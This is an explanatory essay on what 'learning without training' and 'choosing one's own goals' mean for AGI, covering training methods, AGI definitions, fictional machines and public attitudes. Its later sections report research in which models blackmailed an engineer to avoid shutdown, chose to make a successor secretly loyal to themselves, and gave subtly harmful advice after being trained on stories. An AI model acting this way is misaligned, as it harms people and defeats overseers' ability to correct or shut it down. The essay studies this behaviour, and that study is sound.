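# The gap between today's AI and artificial general intelligence that learns without training and chooses its own goals

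## What it would mean to learn without training and choose one's own goals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI with human-level ability across the tasks that people can do. Mark Gubrud first used the phrase in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and quotes the book's description of AGI as systems that have some "autonomous self-control" and could learn to solve problems they knew nothing about when they were created.

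In the popular picture, artificial general intelligence (AGI) picks up any task as a person does, without training for it, and chooses its own goals. Researchers and companies today mostly still include the learning in their definitions but no longer require AGI to choose its goals, so people discussing AGI often mean different things. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be close, with its new model Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

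"Learning without training" and "choosing one's own goals" can each mean several things. Today's models routinely do some of them, and one is impossible for any learner. Telling them apart requires a little knowledge of how a model is made.

### How developers make a model and people use it

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights store what the network has learned, and training means changing them with an optimisation procedure.

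The longest stage is pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software then compares this forecast with the token that really came next and works out an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. Calculus shows in which direction each weight would have to move to make the error smaller, and the software moves every weight a tiny step that way:

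new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

Repeating this over trillions of tokens turns a random formula into one that continues text very well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued to Musser that this seemingly narrow task is special because predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

A pretrained network continues text, so when asked a question it may well produce five more, as a page of homework would. Developers use post-training to make it more helpful. They train the network on examples of good answers. They also have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more probable. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task such as a programming problem, a scoring program checks which attempts work by criteria the developer sets, and training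 makes the steps that led to high scores more probable. Most of a model's readiness to follow instructions and keep working towards a goal comes from post-training.

After that the developer normally freezes the weights, so nothing in a conversation changes what the network has stored. Besides its weights, the model can draw on its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time. If a user pastes in three forms filled out in an unusual house style, the model can usually fill out a fourth in the same style. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model loses the skill when the user starts a new conversation without those forms. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only in training or in context.

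A harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, notes and memory and carries out the model's actions. When the model writes a request to run a program, the harness runs it and puts the result into the context window, and the model continues from there. A model in such a loop is an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and observes the results as it goes. The harness can also save notes to a file and load them later, which gives the system a kind of memory without changing the model's weights. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) reports that most memory in current agents is external in this way and counts this as a limitation.

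The answer to "can it learn?" may differ between the model alone and the model plus its harness. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system because that is what people use, and because its parts are getting hard to separate. They acknowledge the drawback that the same model then seems more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by using a calculator.

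### What "without training" can mean

The mildest reading of "learning without training" is *no task training*, meaning that the system can do a task nobody specifically prepared it for. People do this constantly, and any general system would have to. *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), explains that the ability to learn new skills is a precondition of generality because no developer can optimise a system beforehand for every use that will come up.

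But it is hard to be sure that a task is new to a model that has read much of the internet, because the model may have seen the test itself or many similar ones. Burnell and colleagues therefore want tests that developers keep private. *ARC-AGI Series* describes the puzzle tests of ARC Prize, an organisation inspired by François Chollet's work. It argues that with unlimited training data, developers can give a system skill at almost anything, and that this skill hides how well the system copes with what it has not seen. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 are designed to avoid this problem.

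A stricter reading is *no weight change*, meaning that the system gets better at something while its weights stay fixed. Today's models do this whenever they learn in context. But fixed weights are an odd goal, because when a person learns a trade, the purpose is to change the brain in a lasting way. People who hope for a machine that "learns without training" seem to want experience to change the system permanently, without an engineer having to run a training job.

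Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Definition of AGI* that long context windows mask the lack of long-term memory in today's AI. They say this approach takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest adding a module that would keep adjusting the weights as experience comes in. Such a system would break the "no weight change" rule, but on their account the change would bring it closer to AGI.

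Training a system and using it can overlap. In its analysis of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize credits the top entries of both 2024 and 2025 partly to test-time adaptation, which means adjusting a system to the puzzle in front of it before it answers. Some of this adaptation is a small training run carried out during the test.

In the most extreme reading, learning without training means *no preparation*. This would require a system that can learn anything despite starting with no data and no built-in leanings, which is impossible.

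### Why every learner needs a head start

Suppose a lamp flashes three times, each time red or green, and a learner watches the first two flashes and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences. A learner that always expects the last colour to repeat is right for red-red-red, green-red-red, red-green-green and green-green-green. A learner that always expects a change is right for the other four. Cleverer rules do no better, because each of the four possible openings has two possible endings, and any prediction matches only one of them. Every learner is therefore right for four of the eight sequences, the same as tossing a coin would achieve on average.

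The no-free-lunch theorem is the general version of this. As Majumdar (2026) states it in *The Relativity of AGI*, all learning algorithms have the same expected error when averaged evenly over every possible rule linking inputs to outputs. A learner that does better than average on some tasks therefore does worse on others. To do better than a coin flip, it must favour some possibilities before seeing the evidence, and those possibilities must suit its environment. Experience with earlier lamps does not remove this requirement, since it helps only a learner that already tends to expect new lamps to behave like old ones.

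It is easy to make too much of the theorem, because its result depends entirely on the even average, and our world is nothing like one: colours mostly persist, dropped things fall, and one day resembles the next. A small bias towards regularity could make a very large difference, and the theorem sets no minimum on how small. Majumdar concludes that a claim of general learning means nothing until one names the range of tasks it covers. That seems logically right, but in practice the requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because people who ask for a "general" machine already have a range in mind: the things people do on Earth.

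Even the most general learner in theory has a head start of this kind. The Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence, averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, giving simpler tasks more weight (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). The agent that maximises this score, called AIXI, is a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run, and even AIXI is best only relative to that weighting.

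Humans bring much more to a new task. Hendrycks and colleagues describe human thinking as a collection of abilities honed by evolution. ARC Prize builds its puzzles on what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, mental building blocks that are present at birth or that children acquire very early with hardly any teaching. People then learn throughout childhood and school, and Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines with adults who have at least an upper secondary education. So a person who attempts an unfamiliar task "without training" already has inherited abilities and most of two decades of experience.

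Comparisons between people and machines go wrong if they ignore what each has already learned. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about AIXI. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, they compare it with a network's design and training method, and they compare a trained model with an AIXI that has seen the same data. By the same reasoning, a newborn should be compared with an untrained network and an adult with a trained model, though even this is inexact because evolution has already prepared the newborn.

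The remaining disagreement is about how much preparation a system should need. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet, and ought to learn much better than people do after reading far less. His complaint that current models need too much preparation and get too little out of each page is fair, and the theorem does not answer it.

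### What choosing a goal can mean

A given goal is one that comes from a user, a developer or a training signal, as when the owner of a web shop tells an agent to get the checkout page working again.

The agent reads the error log, reproduces the fault, writes a repair and tests it. Nobody told it to do those things in that order. It chose them as *subgoals*, steps that matter only because they serve another goal. Burnell and colleagues list breaking a problem into subgoals as an ordinary part of problem solving. A bad subgoal can make an agent look as if it chose its own goal. An agent that deletes a customer database to clear an error has done something its user never wanted, but the deletion was still a subgoal if it served the repair.

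The owner also never said that customers should keep the items already in their baskets. A competent agent works this out or asks. It is pursuing an *inferred goal*, meaning that it still serves the owner's wishes but has to reconstruct them. Morris and colleagues want any test for AGI to cover some of the skills this requires, including knowing when to ask for help and modelling what other people think.

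Now suppose that between jobs the agent builds broken web shops for itself and repairs them, picking faults slightly beyond its present ability. This is *invented practice*, in which the agent chooses exercises that nobody requested. Designers can produce it through intrinsic motivation, a built-in reward for exploring or learning without an outside task. The designer has still decided that improvement is worthwhile.

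Last, the agent might stop caring about shops and take up number theory because it finds number theory worth doing. It would then have a new *final goal*, something it pursues for its own sake. This is how people commonly picture a machine choosing its own goals, and it is the hardest case to recognise from outside. A person who leaves accounting for nursing may have changed what they ultimately care about, or may have wanted to be useful all along and found a better way. Their behaviour is the same in both cases, and an observer who knows only what a machine does will often be similarly unable to tell whether its final goal has changed.

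Whether a system can later adopt, drop or revise the goals it pursues for their own sake, without being given replacements, is a more workable standard than whether those goals have no causes. Human goals have causes too, in biology and upbringing, and a standard under which no human chooses any goals is useless for judging machines.

### What four definitions of AGI require

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known economic definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, how a system acquired its skills does not matter, so a machine trained separately for every job in the economy would qualify. For this reason, ARC Prize argues that automating most valuable work is a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence.

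The words "highly autonomous" come closer to self-direction than anything in the other three definitions. They probably do not reach as far as final goals. Work has economic value because somebody wants it done, so a system could carry it out with no supervision at all and still take its purpose from the customer. OpenAI's own later writing fits this reading: OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* gives people the long-term role of "deciding what is worth doing". (The company has since shifted its emphasis. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles from its chief executive, Sam Altman, that are less about a future AGI and more about the present.)

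Google DeepMind's definition, by Morris and colleagues, grades systems by how many kinds of task they handle and how well they perform. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone. These thresholds are more demanding than they look because the comparison group includes only people who have the relevant skill. A machine's English prose, for example, is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. The definition requires the ability to learn new skills, but it doesn't require physical tasks or any particular internal mechanism, so a system could store lasting knowledge in its weights or in a file of notes.

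In this scheme, autonomy has a separate scale, from AI as a tool, which a human fully controls, to AI as an agent. Morris and colleagues write that AGI "is not necessarily synonymous with autonomy", and that people may build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone. Even their example of the highest level is a personal assistant, one that is fully autonomous and can tell when to consult humans.

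In work for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They borrow from the tests that psychologists give to people and score an AI on ten abilities worth 10% each, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. The definition requires lasting learning, because one of the ten abilities is storing new information in long-term memory. GPT-5 scored zero on that ability in 2025.

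The definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues does not require a system to choose its own goals. It lists planning under reasoning and describes it as devising steps towards "a specific goal", which is already given. They use a separate term, "Self-Sustaining AI", for a system that could operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence, and they say that this and related kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, agrees that this approach leaves out autonomous agency and criticizes the definition for never stating whether performing well when prompted is enough.

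ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. The idea comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns existing knowledge and new experience into skill. If two systems start with similar knowledge and go through similar experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. Here too, the tasks come from outside the system. A system that learned every new puzzle as fast as a person would meet the definition even if it never considered whether the puzzles were worth solving.

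So none of the four requires a system to choose its final goals. Some related work comes closer. The list of abilities that Burnell and colleagues drew up at Google DeepMind includes setting and maintaining goals, but the entry doesn't distinguish final goals from subgoals, so a system that sets sensible subgoals and sticks to them would seem to satisfy it. Akinrele and colleagues note that current agents depend on outside instructions, and they list the ability to formulate objectives among the gaps between these agents and a more human-like kind of AI. However, this is a research agenda, which they offer as a step towards AGI.

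Majumdar goes furthest in making autonomy an explicit requirement, and the mathematics is revealing. Draw a goal *g* at random from some collection of goals, and turn it into a task. The system counts as autonomous if

P(score on the task for *g* ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is the pass mark and δ the share of failures that one will put up with. With δ at 0.05, the system must pass on at least 95% of the goals, weighted by how often each comes up. The goals are an input to the formula. Where they come from is somebody else's business.

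All this settles only what the word covers. A machine might still need its own goals to reach human-level ability, and no definition can rule that out.

### A new employee as a test case

Suppose a woman joins the accounts office of a furniture maker, which has an unusual invoicing system she has never seen. A colleague shows it to her twice, and by the end of the week she can run it alone. A month later she knows which customers pay late, and that when the manager asks for "the figures" he means last quarter's. In quiet hours she rebuilds old spreadsheets to get faster, without being told to. Yet her employer supplies the purpose of nearly everything she does at work. Her freedom to choose final goals shows mostly in what she could do, such as resign and train as a nurse.

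| Sense or grade | What the system does | The new employee |
|---|---|---|
| No task training | Manages a task for which nobody specifically prepared it | Yes: two demonstrations of the invoicing system are enough |
| No weight change | Improves while its stored weights stay fixed | No: her brain changes, which is why she still knows it next month |
| No preparation | Learns with no prior data and no built-in leanings | No, and no learner could |
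| Subgoals | Chooses steps that serve another goal | Yes, all day |
| Inferred goals | Works out what someone wants but has not said | Yes: she knows which figures the manager means |
| Invented practice | Sets itself exercises in order to improve | Sometimes: the old spreadsheets |
| Final goals | Adopts or revises what it pursues for its own sake | She can, but the job does not call for it |

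## The fictional machines people have in mind

People who picture a machine that learns by itself and chooses its own goals are often thinking of one from a film. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest about AI and robots, and 50 of them brought up science fiction without prompting. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

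The machines in these stories differ a lot in how they learn and where their goals come from, and some of the deadliest never choose a goal.

### Machines that carry out the goals people gave them

HAL 9000 is the computer that runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). We learn little about its education except that an instructor named Mr. Langley taught it a song. HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to be sound, and the two astronauts who are awake discuss disconnecting HAL. It reads their lips, kills one of them, and then kills the three hibernating crew members. It tells the survivor that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it.

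The sequel, *2010* (1984), explains HAL's behavior more fully. HAL's designer, Dr. Chandra, had built it to process information without distorting or concealing anything, but officials ordered it to hide the mission's real purpose from the two astronauts. Chandra concludes that HAL could not meet both goals, each set by people, and became paranoid. With the crew dead, HAL would no longer have had to deceive anyone.

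In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer to prevent war. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian. The two machines exchange simple arithmetic, then quickly move on to mathematics that no human knows. When the two governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles to get it back. Colossus takes over the world and points out that it was built to prevent war and has done so. It also promises to end famine and disease, which nobody had asked it to do, so its goals have arguably grown. But it still seems mostly to be doing the job it was built for, with far more power than its builders intended.

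The computer in *WarGames* (1983) is more innocent. David, a teenager who thinks he has broken into a games company, starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War on what is really a military computer. The computer keeps playing after he hangs up and tries to launch real missiles to win. When David asks whether this is a game or real, it answers, "What's the difference?" He finally gets it to play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that neither side can win. It then simulates one nuclear war after another, finds the same thing, and stops. Applying a lesson from one game to another is impressive learning, but the computer stops because it has found that it can't win, not because it has started to value peace.

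### Machines that come to care about something new

Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), went through Starfleet Academy and keeps learning on the job. He paints, plays the violin and wants to become more human. In the episode "The Measure of a Man" (1989), a scientist wants to take him apart to learn how to build more androids. Data resigns rather than submit, and a judge rules that he has the right to choose. In "Brothers" (1990), his maker, Noonien Soong, switches on a hidden homing signal, and Data hijacks the starship and flies it to Soong without knowing why. Viewers can argue about how much of Data's wish to be human Soong also built in.

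Samantha, in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), is an operating system that a lonely man named Theodore installs on his computer. She picks her own name after reading a book of names in a fraction of a second, and she tells him that she grows through her experiences. At first she sorts his email. Later she composes music and falls in love with him and 641 other people. In the end, though no user or company wanted it, she and the other operating systems leave humanity for something she can barely explain to him.

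Roz is a service robot who washes up on an island without people in the animated film *The Wild Robot* (2024), adapted from Peter Brown's novel. Her makers built her to complete tasks, so she asks the animals for one, but they run away. She then sits still and listens until she understands their speech. After she accidentally crushes a goose nest, the only surviving gosling takes her for his mother, and an opossum explains that the gosling must learn to eat, swim and fly in time for the autumn migration. Roz treats this as an assignment. She keeps caring about him after he learns to fly and the task is complete, and she resists when her manufacturer sends a robot to collect her. Of all these machines, she shows most clearly how a goal given to a machine could become one it pursues for its own sake.

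Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about digients, childlike software creatures that a company sells as pets. They learn slowly, over years, from the people who raise them. Ana, a former zookeeper who looks after one named Jax, concludes that anyone who wants a mind with twenty years' worth of common sense has to spend twenty years on it. The digients develop friendships, tastes and plans, and two of them want to become legal persons. But adjustable rewards in their software determine what they enjoy. When their world becomes obsolete and their owners need money to move them to a new one, a company offers to pay in return for copies that it can adjust to enjoy being sexual companions. Chiang's characters argue about whether a digient can consent to this, which is a hard question because someone at another company chose what the digients enjoy.

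### Two machines whose goals are unclear

Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films, is the best-known hostile machine, and the films give two accounts of why it attacks people. In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future says that the defence computers came to see all people as a threat, not just those on the other side. Skynet could be applying the goal it was given, defence, far too widely. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet learns very fast after going online and becomes self-aware, and its frightened operators try to shut it down. It responds by firing missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America. Here it fights to survive, either for its own sake or because it has to stay on to carry out its defence goal.

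In the extended version of *Terminator 2*, the robot that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays has a chip that can learn, but Skynet sets these chips to read-only before sending its robots out alone. Developers now do much the same when they freeze a model's weights. The human characters take out the chip and switch the learning back on.

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, the owner of a search engine company, built the robot Ava's mind using people's searches as a record of how they think. He also tapped phones around the world to gather facial expressions and voices. He invites a programmer, Caleb, to judge whether Ava is conscious, but the real test is whether she can get Caleb to help her escape. She succeeds, kills Nathan with another robot's help, and leaves Caleb locked in the building. Escaping may be a goal Nathan gave her for the test, or a subgoal that almost any captive would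 have. But she seems to want to watch people for its own sake. She tells Caleb that she would like to do so at a busy city crossing, and at the end of the film she goes to one.

| Machine | How it learns | Where its goals come from | New final goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL 9000 | An instructor taught it | Its designer and the officials behind the mission | No |
| Colossus | Alone, and by exchanging knowledge with Guardian | Its builders, who wanted to prevent war | Probably not |
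| The *WarGames* computer | By playing against itself | Its programming and the game that David picked | No |
| Skynet | Very fast once online | Military defence, and then survival | Unclear |
| Ava | From searches and phone recordings, then from Caleb | Perhaps Nathan's test, perhaps herself | Unclear |
| Data | Through years of study and work | Partly his maker, partly himself | Yes |
| Samantha | By reading and talking | Her user at first, then herself | Yes |
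| Roz | By watching and listening to animals | Assigned tasks at first, then her bond with the gosling | Yes |
| The digients | Through years of upbringing | Built-in rewards, then upbringing and their own plans | Yes, though a company can edit what they enjoy |

In these nine famous works, which are not a fair sample of science fiction, the machines that clearly adopt new final goals do little harm, though one leaves Theodore heartbroken. HAL, Colossus and the *WarGames* computer kill people or nearly do so while pursuing goals that people gave them. So these stories give little support to the idea that a machine becomes deadly by choosing its own goals. Skynet is the best candidate for such a machine, but it may be defending itself only because defence is its job.

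The machines are more alike in how they learn. Apart from HAL, they keep learning after their makers switch them on, usually retain what they learn, and don't need an engineer to run a training job. They learn much more like the new employee in the accounts office than like a model with fixed weights.

### What people hope for and fear

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. Whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on whether people keep control of the machines. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear that they will lose their identity and become more machine than human. They hope for a life free of work, but fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires,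 but fear that humans will then no longer need each other. They also hope for power over others, but fear that the machines will turn that power against them.

These categories describe what happens to humans and give little information about where a machine's goals come from. HAL and Skynet would presumably both count as uprisings, even though HAL's goals are not its own.

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then examined how widely the British public shared these hopes and fears. They surveyed 1,078 people online from a market research panel, weighting the results to represent the UK population. The survey first asked whether people had heard of AI and how they would describe it to a friend. It then gave a short definition of AI and presented eight scenarios in random order, asking whether people had heard of each one, whether it concerned or excited them, and whether they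 thought it likely. People rated their feelings and the likelihood from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted only ratings of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10 as clear answers.

| Scenario | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| AI replaces the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
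| AI strengthens military power | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| AI lets us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| We become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| We prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |

People were more concerned than excited about six of the eight scenarios, including two that the researchers had classed as hopes. In the scenario the researchers called "Uprising", computers become more powerful than us. The 30% who thought this likely were not all expecting something like Skynet. The question doesn't mention rebellion or hostility, and the computers in it might have no goals of their own. Someone who worried about a bank's software making too many decisions could easily have thought it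 likely too.

The survey also doesn't show that films caused the worry. When people described AI in their own words, a quarter of the answers mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy who wants his mother's love, came up six times and *The Terminator* twice. Cave and colleagues say these numbers are too small to support conclusions.

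The survey also predates today's chatbots. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes a more recent British survey by King's College London, in which jobs were again a major concern and two-thirds of respondents wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development.

### Whether the stories help people think about AI

Interviews can show more about how people use the stories. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 30 students in 2021 and 2022 and another 30 in 2024 and 2025, all from outside technical fields. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

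More than half of the students said they found the bad future easier to talk about than the good one. One explained that it has more drama than a future where everyone is satisfied. Many students thought of *Terminator* first when describing a bad future, and about a third named a film and assumed that the interviewer would know the rest. The good futures were vague or modest, such as better healthcare, voice-controlled homes, and robots that wash the dishes.

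Few took the films as forecasts, however. Only two students considered science fiction highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic, while most thought it greatly exaggerated a grain of truth. They tended to put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films unfairly negative. The second group, many of whom had used ChatGPT or similar tools, relied less on science fiction and talked more about misinformation and jobs. These were young, educated people in one city, so the proportions may well differ elsewhere. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research published up to 2025, similarly concludes that the effect on ordinary people is complex and depends heavily on context.

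It is hard to find recent experiments that show some people a film about dangerous AI, show others something else, and compare their views of AI risk afterwards. The nearest is *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* (2025), in which short written scenes and videos of humanlike service robots reduced people's negative attitudes towards robots by 0.41 standard deviations, a moderate amount. So a brief portrayal can shift feelings about robots, at least for a while. But the robots were friendly and the study did not measure views of AI risk, so the results don't show whether *The Terminator* makes people overestimate the danger.

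One argument for the stories is that they let the public discuss things that would otherwise stay with specialists. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that once a scenario has appeared in fiction, people can reason about it, dismiss it if it is unfounded, or take it more seriously than before. *WarGames*, for example, takes under two hours to explain to a teenager how a machine could start a war without anger, hatred or any understanding of what a war is. A technical paper on badly specified goals will reach far fewer people, and they probably won't remember it as long.

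The same article accepts that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI. Cave and colleagues worry that people who imagine AI as a robot will think about killer robots and overlook problems such as biased algorithms. In TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us "good" AI*, the novelist L. R. Lam says that the many conscious AIs in fiction lead people to think language models are more than they are.

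The stories can also make a real danger sound silly. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days every article about the group's work on AI risk had a Terminator in it. Vicsek and Pinter also say that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot.

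These criticisms fit Skynet much better than they fit HAL or Colossus. HAL has no humanoid body, Colossus bears no grudge, and in both stories the trouble starts with instructions from people in authority. Those plots, remembered accurately, are a decent introduction to how a goal given to a machine can go wrong. Unfortunately, many people think first of the Terminator, even some who have never seen the film.

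### Whether stories about hostile AI make models hostile

The text used to pretrain language models includes discussions of HAL and Skynet. When a model continues a story about an AI facing shutdown, a good prediction is that the AI fights back. Some researchers therefore worry about a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which so much training text describes AI behaving badly that models become misaligned, meaning they act against what their developers and users intend.

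Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained small language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For a second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, using a filter that flagged about 9% of the pretraining text. Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced important choices. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

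The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. These are the shares of bad choices, before any post-training:

| What the model read | Situations that the added documents covered | Situations that they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
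| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a very large effect, but the evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. With two options, random guessing would produce 50% bad choices, so a rise from 45% to 51% moves the model closer to guessing and is little evidence that it learned to act like a villain. In situations that the documents did not cover, the extra bad examples made no difference. The better evidence is that removing AI discussion reduced bad choices in both columns. But the filter removed news and research about AI as well as fiction, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing stories about machines like HAL.

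Post-training reduced the differences but did not remove them. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, versus 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Oddly, the model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

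The researchers also tried fiction by itself. One collection contained rewritten classics, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers suggest this may be because most of the words in a story go to plot and scenery, or because a model this small might not be able to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision.

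In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published tests in which models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. In one scenario, an AI assigned to serve American interests learns that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down, and it finds emails about his affair. Some models threatened to expose him. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's researchers believed the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation."

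The company's more careful technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), considers three explanations for the blackmail: the training meant to make Claude well behaved had accidentally rewarded it, other training had produced it as a side effect, or the safety training had left gaps. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues think the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, but the blackmail test required Claude to act on its own with tools. They suggest that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. Claude also behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as this explanation would predict.

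The researchers then trained models on stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing the values and character it wants Claude to have. A model wrote the stories. They were not about blackmail, but training on them made bad behaviour in the tests less common. Training on a larger collection of stories and other documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models trained on the documents and about 12,000 stories, many of them about an AI staying calm and setting healthy boundaries in difficult conversations, had rates of bad behaviour between 1.3 and 3 times lower than models trained on the documents alone.

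This shows that stories can improve a model, but not that bad stories caused the blackmail, just as a painkiller's success doesn't show that a lack of painkillers caused the headache. Silicon Canals similarly notes that the experiments did not isolate science fiction as the cause. Claude also improved greatly after training on a small set of conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, so fiction was not the only remedy.

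A model can even pick up bad behaviour from stories with no AI in them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) further trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about people helping other people. In 100 of the stories, the helper gives good advice until insulted, then starts giving subtly harmful advice while still sounding friendly. In tests using ordinary conversations on subjects such as medicine and home safety, the model gave harmful advice 16% of the time when the user became rude and never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

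The researchers also showed that a model can pick up a preference. They trained another model, Kimi-K2.6, on stories about a character who willingly helps with spreadsheets but whose body language suggests dislike, which the character never admits. After training, the model was less likely to choose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone. A user who saw only the choice might think the model had developed this preference on its own, but it came from a few thousand stories that somebody else selected.

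Models generally took on more from characters who resembled the helpful assistant they had already learned to be. In another experiment, whenever someone told the characters not to do something, helpful ones started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The trained model mostly talked about bees.

If the same holds for the fiction in pretraining, HAL may be a worse influence than Skynet. Skynet barely speaks, but HAL is calm, courteous and good at its job until the astronauts talk about switching it off. This is a guess, because the experiments used invented people in mostly everyday situations rather than film characters.

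## The view that general intelligence has already arrived

People who say that AGI is already here usually mean that today's models can do so many different things, and so many of them well, that it has become unreasonable not to call them AGI. Hardly any of them think that AGI must also choose its own goals, but they disagree about how it must learn.

### Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might one day look back and say AGI was created "about this time", and that "it might be about this model", Information Age reported. He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

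Brockman explained his thinking at more length in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI's founders once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it hasn't happened that way. He thinks AI will cross most people's threshold somewhere between the model before Astra and the one after it. When the interviewer asked whether AGI has to keep learning, Brockman said the real question was whether the system can learn from you and adapt to your needs. He considers it one of the "details" whether the system keeps its memories in its weights or in a scratchpad of notes, and he said notes had worked far better than almost anyone expected. His account doesn't include self-chosen goals, and he wants human oversight and control to last "forever".

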